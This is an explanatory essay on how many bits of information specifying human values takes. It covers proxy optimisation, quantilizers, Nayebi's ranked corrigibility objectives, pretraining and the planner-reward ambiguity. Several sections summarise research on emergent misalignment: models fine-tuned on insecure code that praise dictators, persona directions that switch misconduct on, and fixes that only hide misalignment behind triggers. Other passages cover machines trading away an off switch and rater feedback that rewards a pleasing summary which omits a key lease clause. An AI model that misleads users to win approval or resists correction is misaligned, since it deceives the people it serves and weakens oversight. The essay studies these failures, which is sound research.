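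Their second theorem gives conditions under which this is sure to leave people worse off. If the missing attributes can fall far enough, true utility falls below any chosen level. The main condition is that the feasible states above any level of utility form a closed and bounded set. This condition fails if, for example, unlimited gains in one attribute could make up for the loss of another. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom fits the theorem fairly well, since novelty is the missing attribute and the mind has a use for everything that novelty would require.

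According to Cross and colleagues, the philosopher Sven Neth in 2026 called the result insightful but said it covered too narrow a range of proxies. A proxy can be sensitive to every attribute and still be simpler than V, and Neth thinks such proxies deserve study too. This seems right, because designers who know that people care about infections will probably include them in the proxy in some form, and then have to decide how many infections a shorter waiting list is worth.

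Cross and colleagues study this case, in which the proxy increases with every attribute but may weigh them differently. The guarantee is better than for a missing attribute, because the machine always moves toward the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. However, every state on the frontier maximizes some proxy of this kind, so the worst possible result is the frontier state that people like least. In their restaurant example, one proxy that increases with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction leads the agent to serve as many meals as possible with no satisfaction at all.

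The damage from wrong weights depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose people's value is 2a + b, and the proxy has the weights reversed, a + 2b. If the feasible states are a quarter of a disc, so that a² + b² is at most 1, the state that maximises the proxy gives people 80% of the best possible value. If a and b trade off along a straight line, with a + b at most 1, maximising the proxy produces only b, and people get 50%. An error in the weights as small as the green-tea drinker's would lose almost no value on the disc. On the straight line it would lose none unless it changed which weight was larger, and then the loss would be small because the two weights would have to be nearly equal. A full catastrophe requires a state that is neither better nor worse in every respect than any other feasible state, and Cross and colleagues consider regions with such a state possible but not very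 natural.

### How many bits must a safe proxy contain?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a minimum for such a target. It assumes that the designer fixes a proxy in advance and that the machine is capable enough to find the best policy for it. It compares this machine with two robots that have no information about what people want. The first moves at random, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and optimises a random reward function, and it rearranges the world into something people would not recognise. A proxy counts as safe if its results stay above some threshold s between these two outcomes.

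Let r be a number slightly above the value of optimising a random reward function. Let a be the chance that a capable machine could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest. The theorem states that the information a safe proxy contains about the true reward is at least

(1/a) × [s log2(s/r) + (1 − s) log2((1 − s)/(1 − r))] bits.

With a threshold of 0.5 and r = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. The factor 1/a matters much more. Suppose outcomes fall into a million groups and the machine will be able to reach only one of them. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy needs a safe outcome at the top of every group. At 4 bits each, this takes 4 million bits, and a billion groups would take 4 billion.

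The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. This makes V a lookup table, but someone who knows that people dislike one blackout can infer a good deal about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known categories that share a value. They argue that the factor 1/a stays about as large, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. That may hold for narrow categories. But no machine could bring about one exact sequence of customer demands, while a competent one could almost certainly bring about some year without a blackout. For categories that broad, 1/a is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits.

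The paper's illustration also overstates the first factor. It suggests that specifying one outcome for a coding agent, meaning a complete record of what the agent will observe, could take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But the bracket in the formula grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a billion is safe, that takes about 30 bits, however long the record is. The paper argues convincingly that a fixed proxy must cover many contingencies, but its numbers don't show that specifying human values takes terabytes.

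### Limiting the optimisation

All of these disasters require strong optimisation. For example, suppose that in a world of a million states, 1,000 have a human value of 0.9, one has a value of 0, and the rest have a value of 0.5. The proxy is correct except that it gives the worst state a value of 1. The Boltzmann optimiser, which Cross and colleagues describe, multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k × proxy value), where k sets the strength of optimisation, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If all states start out equally probable, the expected human value is 0.50 at k = 0 and rises to 0.88 at k = 30. By k = 100 it has fallen to 0.04, because almost all the probability is now on the worst state.

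Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy and some degree of optimisation do better than having no useful machine. The only condition is that the best ignorant policies do not always turn out equally well. Like the theorems on catastrophic proxies, this shows only that such a proxy and degree exist, and the designer still has to find the right degree. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a fine-tuned language model close to its pretrained version, or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues add that limiting optimisation also limits how useful the machine can be.

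Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a 2016 design that Cross and colleagues recommend, limits optimisation differently. It picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, instead of always choosing the action with the highest score. No action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as under the base distribution. In the world of a million states, a quantilizer that picks from the top 0.1% chooses among 999 good states and the exception. Its expected human value is 0.899, and it lands on the exception once in a thousand choices on average.

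This method can replace some of the missing bits because the designer doesn't need to know where the error is. But the risk accumulates, and after a thousand independent choices the system has probably hit the error at least once. The guarantee also depends on a base distribution that rarely produces disasters. An uninformed base distribution is safe only because it rarely produces anything effective, so choosing from its top 0.1% would not yield a cure for a disease if the base had almost no chance of producing one.

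### Agreement on many objectives

Instead of a cruder copy of V, designers could aim at a smaller part of it. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that they have to, because encoding all human values is intractable for any method. He considers N agents, who may be people or AI systems, and M objectives, each of which gives every state a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and different private knowledge. They exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with a probability greater than 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that there are objectives and starting beliefs for which any way of communicating takes at least on the order of

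M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to state a number to within ε, about 6.6 for a tolerance of 1%. N² reflects the number of pairs of agents. The allowed failure rate δ doesn't appear in this bound. The bound is given only up to a constant factor, so any figures are only indicative. With a constant of 1, 100 agents and 1,000 objectives require 66 million bits. One person and one machine with the same objectives require about 27,000 bits, which 74,000 comparisons could supply at 0.36 bits each. Reaching the low estimate of 8 × 10^8 bits with one person and one machine would take 30 million objectives.

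The bound applies to the worst case, as the words "there are objectives" indicate. The objectives in that case are constructed so that agreement requires a lot of communication, and agreeing on one does not reduce the communication needed for the next. This resembles the earlier example of a person whose answers are a list of coin tosses. Actual human objectives overlap, so agreement on one usually helps with others. Agents who already agree need to exchange no messages, and most people start out agreeing that a child should not be hurt. To apply the formula to V, one would need to know how many independent objectives people have. Nayebi doesn't estimate this, so the proof doesn't show that human values are among the intractable sets of objectives.

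Nayebi gets larger numbers by restricting how the agents communicate. Suppose they first work out a shared starting belief through a particular set of equations, and no bit of a message can change the likelihoods by more than a constant factor. The bound becomes M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are and D is the number of states of the smallest objective. The railway junction with 30 switches has a D of about a billion. With a ν of 0.1, two agents discussing one objective would need around 430 million bits in the worst case. Real agents could avoid this by discussing the rule against conflicting routes instead of the individual states. Nayebi also proves an upper bound, showing that the agents can always reach agreement with a number of messages that grows in proportion to D when D is large.

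### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi concludes that people should settle on a small number of values for each use of AI. His companion paper proposes one small set for general use, built around corrigibility, which means letting people correct a machine or switch it off. The set has five objectives in strict order: defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth without misleading, avoid actions that remove future options, and pursue the machine's task. No gain in one objective can justify any loss in an objective above it.

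Under certain conditions on the gaps between the levels, he proves that the best policy for such a machine is corrigible. He also proves that the chance of failure grows only in proportion to the machine's errors in learning and planning. If a designer instead combines the objectives into a single score, the machine may trade the off switch for better performance on the task. One reader objected that strict ranking is impractical, since a machine that is never certain about its first objective would never get to the others. The answer was that the safety objectives are tests of the next step rather than long-term goals, and the machine can always satisfy the first one by waiting for approval.

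Ranking five objectives takes 7 bits, since there are 120 possible orders. Defining the concepts in the objectives takes more. If that requires about 20 ideas, and each needs the 300 bits that Mollica and Piantadosi estimated for the meaning of a word, the total is 6,000 bits, which about 17,000 comparisons could supply. That total would be more than 100,000 times smaller than the low estimate for V. But the number of ideas is a guess, and the 300-bit estimate is for a learner with some prior knowledge of meanings.

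Each of these concepts has difficult cases. The machine has to recognise whether approval won by flattery counts, and whether it is off when a copy is still running on another server. The objective of preserving options has the most hidden content. Every action changes the world irreversibly in some detail, so the machine needs to know which changes matter. Felling an old oak removes options in a way that printing a page does not, and the difference lies in what people value. A reader asked where the list forbids killing everyone, and Nayebi answered that the fourth objective covers it, because killing everyone would destroy many future options. This works only if the machine's measure of options gives people the right weight, and that weight is a part of V that the supposedly smaller target has to include.

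Even so, the four safety objectives probably need much less of V than a full specification does. The machine doesn't have to know whether a widow would rather have company or be left alone, as long as it asks her and accepts the answer. Another comment on Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the advantage with a telephone number. Someone who tries to memorise the whole number will probably get it wrong, but someone who writes down each digit on hearing it, and can ask for corrections, will usually get it right. A corrigible machine lets people correct its fifth objective in the same way, so the theorem on safe proxies, which assumes a proxy fixed in advance, doesn't apply to it. But an error in the definition of deference could stop the machine from accepting corrections.

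## Does a trained model's knowledge reduce the feedback needed?

Most of the comparison counts so far assumed a learner that starts without relevant knowledge. In practice, developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which is called pretraining, and then collect feedback on its behaviour. The text includes advice columns, court judgments, novels and arguments about who behaved badly, so the model may have learned much of V before anyone gives it feedback. In that case people only have to supply K(V|D), where D is the trained model, and this could be far smaller than K(V).

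### How long is the pointer?

Suppose the model has learned ten million concepts, one of which is "what people value". Identifying that concept among the ten million takes log2(10^7) bits, or about 23. At 0.36 bits per comparison, people could convey this in about 65 well-chosen comparisons. Under the low estimate of V, a learner that had to acquire V from scratch would need 2.2 billion. At 1 bit per character of English, the phrase "what people really want" also carries about 23 bits.

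V may not be a single item on the list. A weighted mixture of twenty of the model's concepts, with 8 bits for each weight, would take about 560 bits to describe, or 1,600 comparisons, which is still very few. A more serious risk is that the model's concepts are incomplete. If they lack a thousandth of the information in V, by the low estimate, feedback has to supply the missing 800,000 bits, which takes 2.2 million comparisons. Nobody has measured how much of V a language model has learned, so K(V|D) could be a few dozen bits or many millions.

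Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) estimated the equivalent quantity for simpler tasks in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task given a model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task using the model. No one can compute that length, so they built many short programs and recorded the score of each. Some programs contained only a prompt, some contained compressed training examples, and some contained a small set of extra weights for the model. On a test of school maths problems, the pretrained models got at most 29.6% of the answers right without help. With a program of 4,358 bits, the size of 545 characters of plain text, Olmo3-32B got 72.2% right.

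At 0.36 bits each, 12,000 comparisons would carry that much information. However, this figure covers only the finished program, not the search that found it. The researchers could recognise a good program because maths problems have known answers. V has no known answers to check against, so an equally short program for V might exist without anyone being able to tell it from the others.

Higher scores also took much longer programs. A smaller pretrained model, Olmo3-7B, needed about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score and 25 million to reach its best score on an instruction-following test. After its developers trained it further, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, although this training had included material for both tests. These lengths are all upper bounds.

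The idea that pretraining supplies most of what an assistant needs became prominent in 2023, when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model for their LIMA project by training it further on a thousand specialised examples. The resulting assistant followed instructions well. If each example held a 200-word answer, the set came to about 1.2 million bits. Critics later found that performance on many tasks kept improving with more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the information a task requires depends on the score required. The same probably holds for V. A model that learns ordinary courtesy from a thousand examples may need far more to handle a dispute over a will.

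### Where the other bits come from

Nayebi proved that agreeing on many objectives can take a great deal of communication. A reader on LessWrong suggested to him that human values could be large, complex and fragile and yet almost entirely deducible from the text a model reads in pretraining, so that feedback would only have to supply a pointer to them. Nayebi answered that his lower bound still applies, wherever the bits come from, because a pointer is a compressed index into a large space of hypotheses, and constructing it means resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining. The reader agreed, but observed that 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) amount to about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to get than others.

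Nayebi is right that the pointer doesn't remove the need to supply the information in V, because a short pointer works only if the rest of V is already in the model. But the reader is right that the source of the bits matters. People wrote the text for their own reasons, and a developer can use it without paying 18,000 annotators for a year. The reader's figure counts each character as a full byte. At 1 bit per character, the text holds about 1.2 × 10^14 bits, which is 150,000 times the low estimate of V and 15 times the high one. The text could therefore cover the low estimate even if only a small part of it were about values.

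Nayebi's framework also gives a reason to expect pretraining to reduce the feedback needed. An early version of his paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), cites Scott Aaronson's result that two agents with the same starting beliefs can agree within ε, with failure rate δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. With an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, that is roughly 2,000 messages, however many states the world has. Nayebi considers identical starting beliefs unrealistic for a person and a machine, and unlikely even for two people, but pretraining on human writing could still bring the beliefs closer. In the railway example with a billion states, reducing the distance between them from 0.1 to 0.001 would lower his worst-case bound from about 430 million bits to 4.3 million.

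Text teaches a model what both cruelty and kindness are, but it doesn't mark which of the ten million concepts is the goal. Someone has to specify the goal through feedback, which costs more to collect than text. The 23-bit figure is based on the assumption that every answer helps separate the right concept from the wrong ones.

### Rival concepts that fit the same feedback

The model's list also contains concepts that resemble "what people value", such as "what raters approve of", "what people say they value" and "what a company would be comfortable publishing". All of them imply that an assistant should answer politely and shouldn't recommend theft. If two concepts give the same probability to every answer that people supply, Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factors, so the ratio between them never changes. To distinguish them, the learner needs feedback on cases where they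 predict different answers.

If the rival's description, given the model, is d bits shorter than V's, it takes d bits of evidence for V over the rival to make the two equally probable, as with the 10-bit and 20-bit hypotheses earlier. If the answers contained no errors and both concepts predicted every answer with certainty, one contested case would eliminate the rival. With errors, each contested case provides less evidence. The table shows a case where V gives one of two answers a probability of 84%, people choose that answer 84% of the time, and the rival is 20 bits shorter.

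| Probability the rival gives to that answer | Average evidence against the rival, in bits per answer | Answers needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 80% | 0.0075 | about 2,700 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 55 |
| 16% | 1.6 | 12 |

A dozen answers would be enough to distinguish the concepts if they came from cases where the concepts make opposite predictions. A million comparisons may include thousands of such cases, but the calculation assumes that people's answers in them follow V. When the rival concept is "what raters approve of", the raters' answers follow the rival by definition.

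For example, a tenant asks a model to summarise a forty-page lease. One summary is clear and pleasant but leaves out a clause that lets the landlord end the tenancy early. The other is clumsy but includes the clause. A rater who has no time to read the lease prefers the pleasant summary, although the tenant, and probably the rater on reflection, would want the clumsy one. If 1% of a million comparisons are like this, and raters pick the pleasing answer 84% of the time, the feedback contains about 16,000 bits of evidence for approval over V. This would outweigh an initial advantage of thousands of bits for V, and collecting more comparisons would widen the gap.

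Better answers to contested questions have to come from someone who has read the lease. The learner must also know which answers were carefully checked, because otherwise 10,000 misleading answers would outweigh a dozen checked ones. One suitable hypothesis is that ordinary ratings follow approval while checked answers follow V. It takes a few more bits to describe than either concept alone, but it fits both kinds of answer. A competing hypothesis is that checked answers follow what careful checkers approve of, which is closer to V but still wrong wherever the checkers are. Separating a person's mistakes from their wants in general is the harder problem of the planner-reward pair, which a preference for short descriptions may or may not solve.

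John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, considered a similar difficulty in a LessWrong discussion about whether alignment lacks information. Another participant argued that it doesn't, since pointing a camera at almost anything, or reading anything on the internet, gives some information about human values. The participant thought people instead lack a way to use the information to give a machine particular aims. Wentworth replied that lacking information and lacking a way to use it are the same problem, because a bit is the ability to halve a space of possibilities. In his view, if we can't use data to narrow the space towards human values, the data doesn't contain information about them.

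The other participant answered that a channel's capacity is only an upper limit on what people can achieve with it. If two people on an excellent phone line speak different languages, more bandwidth won't help them understand each other. Wentworth then conceded that getting enough bits is less difficult than getting bits about human values. The lease example supports this, since the 10,000 ratings contain thousands of bits about what pleases a busy rater and none about whether the tenant wanted the missing clause.

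The other participant was also right that a developer who has the right bits still needs a procedure to make the chosen concept govern what the machine does. Wentworth's definition obscures this need, and the 23-bit calculation assumes that the procedure exists. Developers do have one crude procedure, fine-tuning. Experiments on it show that a few examples can change a model's overall behavior, and that the person choosing the examples may have little control over which concept they specify.

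### When narrow training changes everything

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 chosen in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented almost the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

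One explanation is that the model treats its training data as evidence about the author. A person who slips security holes into a stranger's program without a warning is probably careless or malicious in other ways. If the model already has a concept of such a person, "write like that person" may be a shorter addition to what it knows than "write insecure code, but behave well otherwise". The examples would then pick out that concept rather than teach it. Nadaf contrasts this with an explanation in which some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task also affect other behaviour.

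There is some evidence for a shared concept. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare that activity before and after fine-tuning. One feature, associated with a toxic persona, had the strongest control over emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) changed single features by hand in four open models. This produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in models that had behaved well, and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. A search for the origin of these features in a million web documents from a pretraining collection found recurring stories about villains and domination.

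Nadaf looked for the concept before any harmful training. He had a 14-billion-weight model read the same response twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected how the model represented the speaker. In each of four subjects, including medicine and code, he summarised these differences as four directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional internal state. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 650 times more than random ones would. When he blocked the shared directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero. When he added them to the original model, it rose to as much as 45.4%.

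These results are striking but have major limitations. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have prevented more than the spread. Nadaf worked alone and tested a single model already trained as an assistant, so his results can't show that the directions came from pretraining. When he ran Betley's code, the version framed as a course produced at least as many misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0%) as the plain version (1.8 to 5.2%), the opposite of the original finding. He did detect the expected difference in the first step of training, but it was small.

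*An Emergent Mirage (2026)* reports that the effect depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely due to the lengths of the responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models back and forth between good and bad conduct repeatedly. This is a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' finding that a few hundred harmless examples restored good conduct, although their result may have a different cause.

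The most useful result on how much feedback is needed may concern which of several rival hypotheses a trained network learns. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report that they isolated a representation of general misalignment inside a model. Models can learn to give harmful answers only on the subject of the training data, but they found the general solution to be more stable and more efficient. So a trained network does seem to favour some hypotheses over others that fit its data equally well, as a learner with a simplicity prior would. But experts could not say in advance which hypotheses those would be, since those in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that narrow training would cause general misalignment. The same difficulty applies to estimating d, the head start that "what raters approve of" has over V.

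### One direction and an elephant

Some people take emergent misalignment as evidence that human values are simple. If a single direction inside a model controls whether it gives bad medical advice, writes insecure code and admires tyrants, then perhaps good and bad conduct vary along very few dimensions. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of this idea suggested that training a model to be good in many respects could likewise make it good in the rest.

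Another participant objected that such a direction only gives scores on a scale the model already has. It doesn't describe goodness, and the scale itself may be arbitrarily complicated. Models probably also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one 16-bit number. The first participant accepted this and said the model's conception of goodness lies in all the weights the direction acts on. An 8-billion-weight model takes up 8 gigabytes and also has to store everything else it knows, so a decent approximation of goodness takes at most that much, or 6.4 × 10^10 bits. This upper bound is higher than all but two of the figures in the earlier table of estimates, so it does little to narrow the range.

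The elephant objection succeeds against claims about K(V), but it doesn't affect K(V|D), which is all that feedback has to supply. Someone who has the model needs only a number that means "more of this". One direction in Nadaf's model takes about 82,000 bits to write out at 16 bits per coordinate, which is 230,000 comparisons. His recipe for finding such directions is much shorter, because it needs only some contrasting descriptions of a speaker and a few lines of code.

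However, a short pointer to a broad contrast between good and bad does not yet pick out V. The experimenters chose contrasts such as reckless against cautious, and Vetter and colleagues traced the features they studied to stories about villains. Villains are bad by all three standards of "what people value", "what raters approve of" and "what a company would publish". A model could sit at the good end of such a direction and still write the lease summary that omits a clause, because the omission is not villainous. So the experiments provide decent evidence that people can specify some notion of good conduct with little feedback, but almost none on how much feedback it takes to choose among the notions that count villains as bad.

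The direction may also contain information unrelated to values. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit? (2026)* computes such a direction by averaging the differences between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts, and warns that it may also encode differences in content or style. Nadaf checked for this and found that about 18% of the shared persona directions overlapped with directions for style.

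Misalignment also seems to have more than one dimension. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and scored each on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They used 3,202 test items and left out those that matched the subject of the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment scored very differently on the individual behaviours. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that emergent misalignment was broad but uneven across questions.

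An experiment on honesty suggests how separate the parts of V can be. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence (2026)* describes a 70-billion-weight model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed its internal state towards honesty, using a direction taken from the original model. Its honesty score rose to between 75% and 79%, but it still gave misaligned answers between 21% and 24% of the time. If V varied along a single dimension, raising honesty above its original level should have removed the remaining misaligned answers too.

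If a few thousand examples can change a model's conduct in general, then a few thousand examples chosen for another purpose can do so too. Betley and colleagues showed the model code, and they had not set out to teach it whatever it inferred about the code's author. A designer who relies on a small K(V|D) therefore has to check what all the training data points to, including data that nobody thinks of as feedback on values. Testing afterwards may not be enough, because Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some fixes only hid the misalignment, and models that passed standard tests still misbehaved when a particular context triggered it.

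### Does knowing what people value help?

A dispute that began in 2023 concerns what has to happen after a model has learned V. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should change the minds of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's institute was later named. He separated two problems that he thought they had expected to be hard: specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and getting a machine to care about maximising that function. He did not accuse them of predicting that machines would fail to understand people.

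Barnett claimed that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the specification problem because people can question it and get sensible answers about which outcomes are good, whereas a machine that merely understood values might lie or stay silent. A developer could in principle use a later model of this kind as the value function for another machine. The function would then be part of D, and the pointer would be little more than the name of the model and the question "how good is this outcome?" Barnett concluded that the complexity of value is a reason to have machines learn values instead of writing them out by hand, but is little evidence about whether alignment is hard.

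The standard reply is that the machine may know what people value without being motivated by it. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, compares the machine to people who have learned about evolution. Someone can understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still have no objection to contraceptives, because knowing this doesn't change what she wants. A machine could similarly have an excellent concept of V but act on something else that its training rewarded.

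The contraceptive example is also a case of a missing contrast. For most of human history, people who wanted sex had children as a result, so selection had little chance to separate the desire for sex from a desire for descendants. Contraceptives are the contested case, and they arrived too late to affect what people want. But our ancestors had no concept of reproductive fitness, so selection could not have given them a pointer to it, however many generations passed. A pretrained model already has a concept of what people value before feedback begins. This difference favours Barnett's view, but it only makes V a candidate. Training still has to select V over its rivals, and the lease example shows how ordinary feedback can select against it.

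Barnett's critics also doubted that answers as good as an ordinary person's are good enough. One argued that an approximate pointer to human values is unlikely to pick them out, because reality doesn't correct errors in values as it does errors in beliefs. A model that overestimates a bridge's strength will eventually see it fall, but nothing comparable happens to a model that puts too little weight on privacy. As with the proxies discussed earlier, this matters most when a powerful machine optimises hard. Barnett thought that a standard above human moral judgement was unreasonable and inconsistent with what MIRI had written. He pointed out that the 2007 essay on wishes refers to all the judgements "you would make", which are an ordinary person's.

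About a year later, Barnett restated the argument in terms of behaviour. He wrote that around 2015, many people on LessWrong expected developers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would then pursue literally and to extremes. Language models usually do what their users meant. That answers part of the objection about caring, because a model that carries out the intention behind a request is doing more than describing it. But the evidence comes mostly from requests where the user's intention, the user's approval and V all recommend the same action. Cases like the lease, where the wrong answer would please the user, test whether the model has the right pointer, and we can't tell from a record of satisfied users how it does on them.

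## Can a preference for simple explanations find values in behaviour?

A machine that watched someone work, shop and argue for years would receive far more bits than that person's comparisons could carry, and by the earlier error bounds an ideal learner would come to predict their choices almost perfectly. Inverse reinforcement learning must also infer what people want from what they do, which is hard because people make mistakes. Someone who loses a chess game usually wanted to win, but a machine can infer this only if it can separate the player's wants from her skill. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone does not determine this separation, and argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't either.

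### Four accounts of a lost game

A policy, written π, gives a person's action in every possible situation, including those that never arise. Armstrong and Mindermann explain a policy by a planner-reward pair. The reward R scores each action in each situation. The planner p takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. The pair fits the person if p(R) = π. They assume the learner is given all of π, which is more than any real observer could know, so further observation cannot favour one fitting pair over another.

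Suppose Maria tries to win a chess game, overlooks an attack on her queen, and loses. At least four pairs fit everything she does.

| Account | What Maria wants | How she chooses her moves | What a machine serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | To win | She looks for winning moves but misses some threats | Warn her about the queen |
| Fitted | To make exactly the moves she makes | Perfectly | Let her lose the queen |
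| Indifferent | Nothing | She follows a fixed rule that ignores her wants | Anything at all |
| Negated | To lose | She picks the moves that suit the opposite of what she wants | Help her lose |

The fitted reward is 1 for whatever action π picks and 0 for every other action, so a planner that always takes the highest reward reproduces π. The indifferent planner returns π for any reward. The table pairs it with a reward of zero everywhere, but any other reward would fit equally well, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. In the negated account, the planner −p treats each reward as p would treat its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

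Watching more games would not help, because all four accounts make the same predictions about every game Maria could play. Other ambiguities seem easier to settle. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game when only one of the 990 pairs of cards he could hold would beat her. She may want his money and have worked out the odds, or she may be fond of him, think his confidence means he holds the winning pair, and want him to win. We could find out by watching a hand in which she can see Bob's cards. But this works only if we assume that Alice acts on her wants when she has the facts, which is already an assumption about her planner.

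### How many bits each account takes

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by picking the simplest. The corresponding method here is to apply the universal prior to planner-reward pairs. Take any pair that fits, including the shortest. A few instructions apply p to R and produce π. A few more turn π into the indifferent pair, by writing a planner that always returns π and a reward that is always zero, or into the fitted pair. If all these instructions take c bits, then for every fitting pair (p, R)

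K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

and the same holds for the fitted pair. Both are therefore within c bits of the shortest possible explanation, and within about c bits of the policy itself. The negated pair needs only two minus signs more than the reasonable one, so it is about as long as the reasonable pair, whatever that length is.

If describing a person's behaviour takes 10^10 bits, as Bar-Yam guessed, a c of 100 bits is a hundred-millionth of the total. However, the relative weights depend on the absolute difference in length, so a 100-bit difference changes them by a factor of 2^100. The inequality allows the reasonable pair to be up to c bits shorter than the indifferent and fitted pairs, in which case a simplicity prior would favour it, or much longer.

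Penalising slow programs changes little. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy. The fitted pair is slower because it runs the policy once for each available action. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, this slowdown adds about 5 bits under Levin's penalty for running time. Limiting the length of the planner alone or the reward alone also fails, because the fitted pair has a very short planner and the indifferent pair has the shortest possible reward.

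### Is the reasonable pair longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is well above the minimum length, mainly because it contains information about mistakes. One can calculate from the reasonable pair how much Maria loses in every situation by not choosing the best move. In the fitted and indifferent accounts, she never loses anything. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains only the price each person would pay. A reasonable pair must also determine how much of that price comes from the digits and how much from a liking for chocolate.

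They add that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants in one study gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A division into planner and reward therefore seems to contain information that isn't in π, about whoever made the division.

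This argument is suggestive but has a gap, because a program that determines more can still be the shortest one. For example, suppose a weak chess program scores positions and looks two moves ahead. The shortest description of its moves is probably its own code, which already has a part that scores and a part that searches. The fitted and indifferent accounts would then be that code plus the extra instructions. If those instructions take 20 bits, the reasonable account starts out about a million times as probable as either.

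Nobody knows whether the shortest program for a person's behaviour contains a reward function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions the common practice, borrowed from rational choice theory, of defining human values as preferences. If people aren't even approximately maximising a reward, the shortest program need not contain one.

Even for the chess program, the sign of the reward would be doubtful, because it depends on the description language. If the language's basic search instruction finds the highest score, the account in which the program wants to win is a few bits shorter, but if the instruction finds the lowest score, the negated account may be shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the choice of language matters, since one could invent a language in which the code for the reasonable pair is a single 0. Their result holds only for languages in which the extra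 instructions are short.

One reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, objected that the constant could be large and that the assumption about the complexity of biases needed more rigorous support. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after the authors replied. The conjecture probably matters less than this dispute suggests. If it is false, a learner with a suitable language might get the right answer, but only because whoever picked the language had also picked the answer.

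A machine could therefore learn all of π, predict everything Maria will ever do, and still not know V. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to this situation. Whatever the machine does, there is a reward that fits all its observations and under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. As with the biased votes on medical questions, the machine may lack only one bit, here the sign of the reward, but more observation will not provide it.

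### Assumptions about how people err

People work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. Perhaps a designer could supply these assumptions with little effort.

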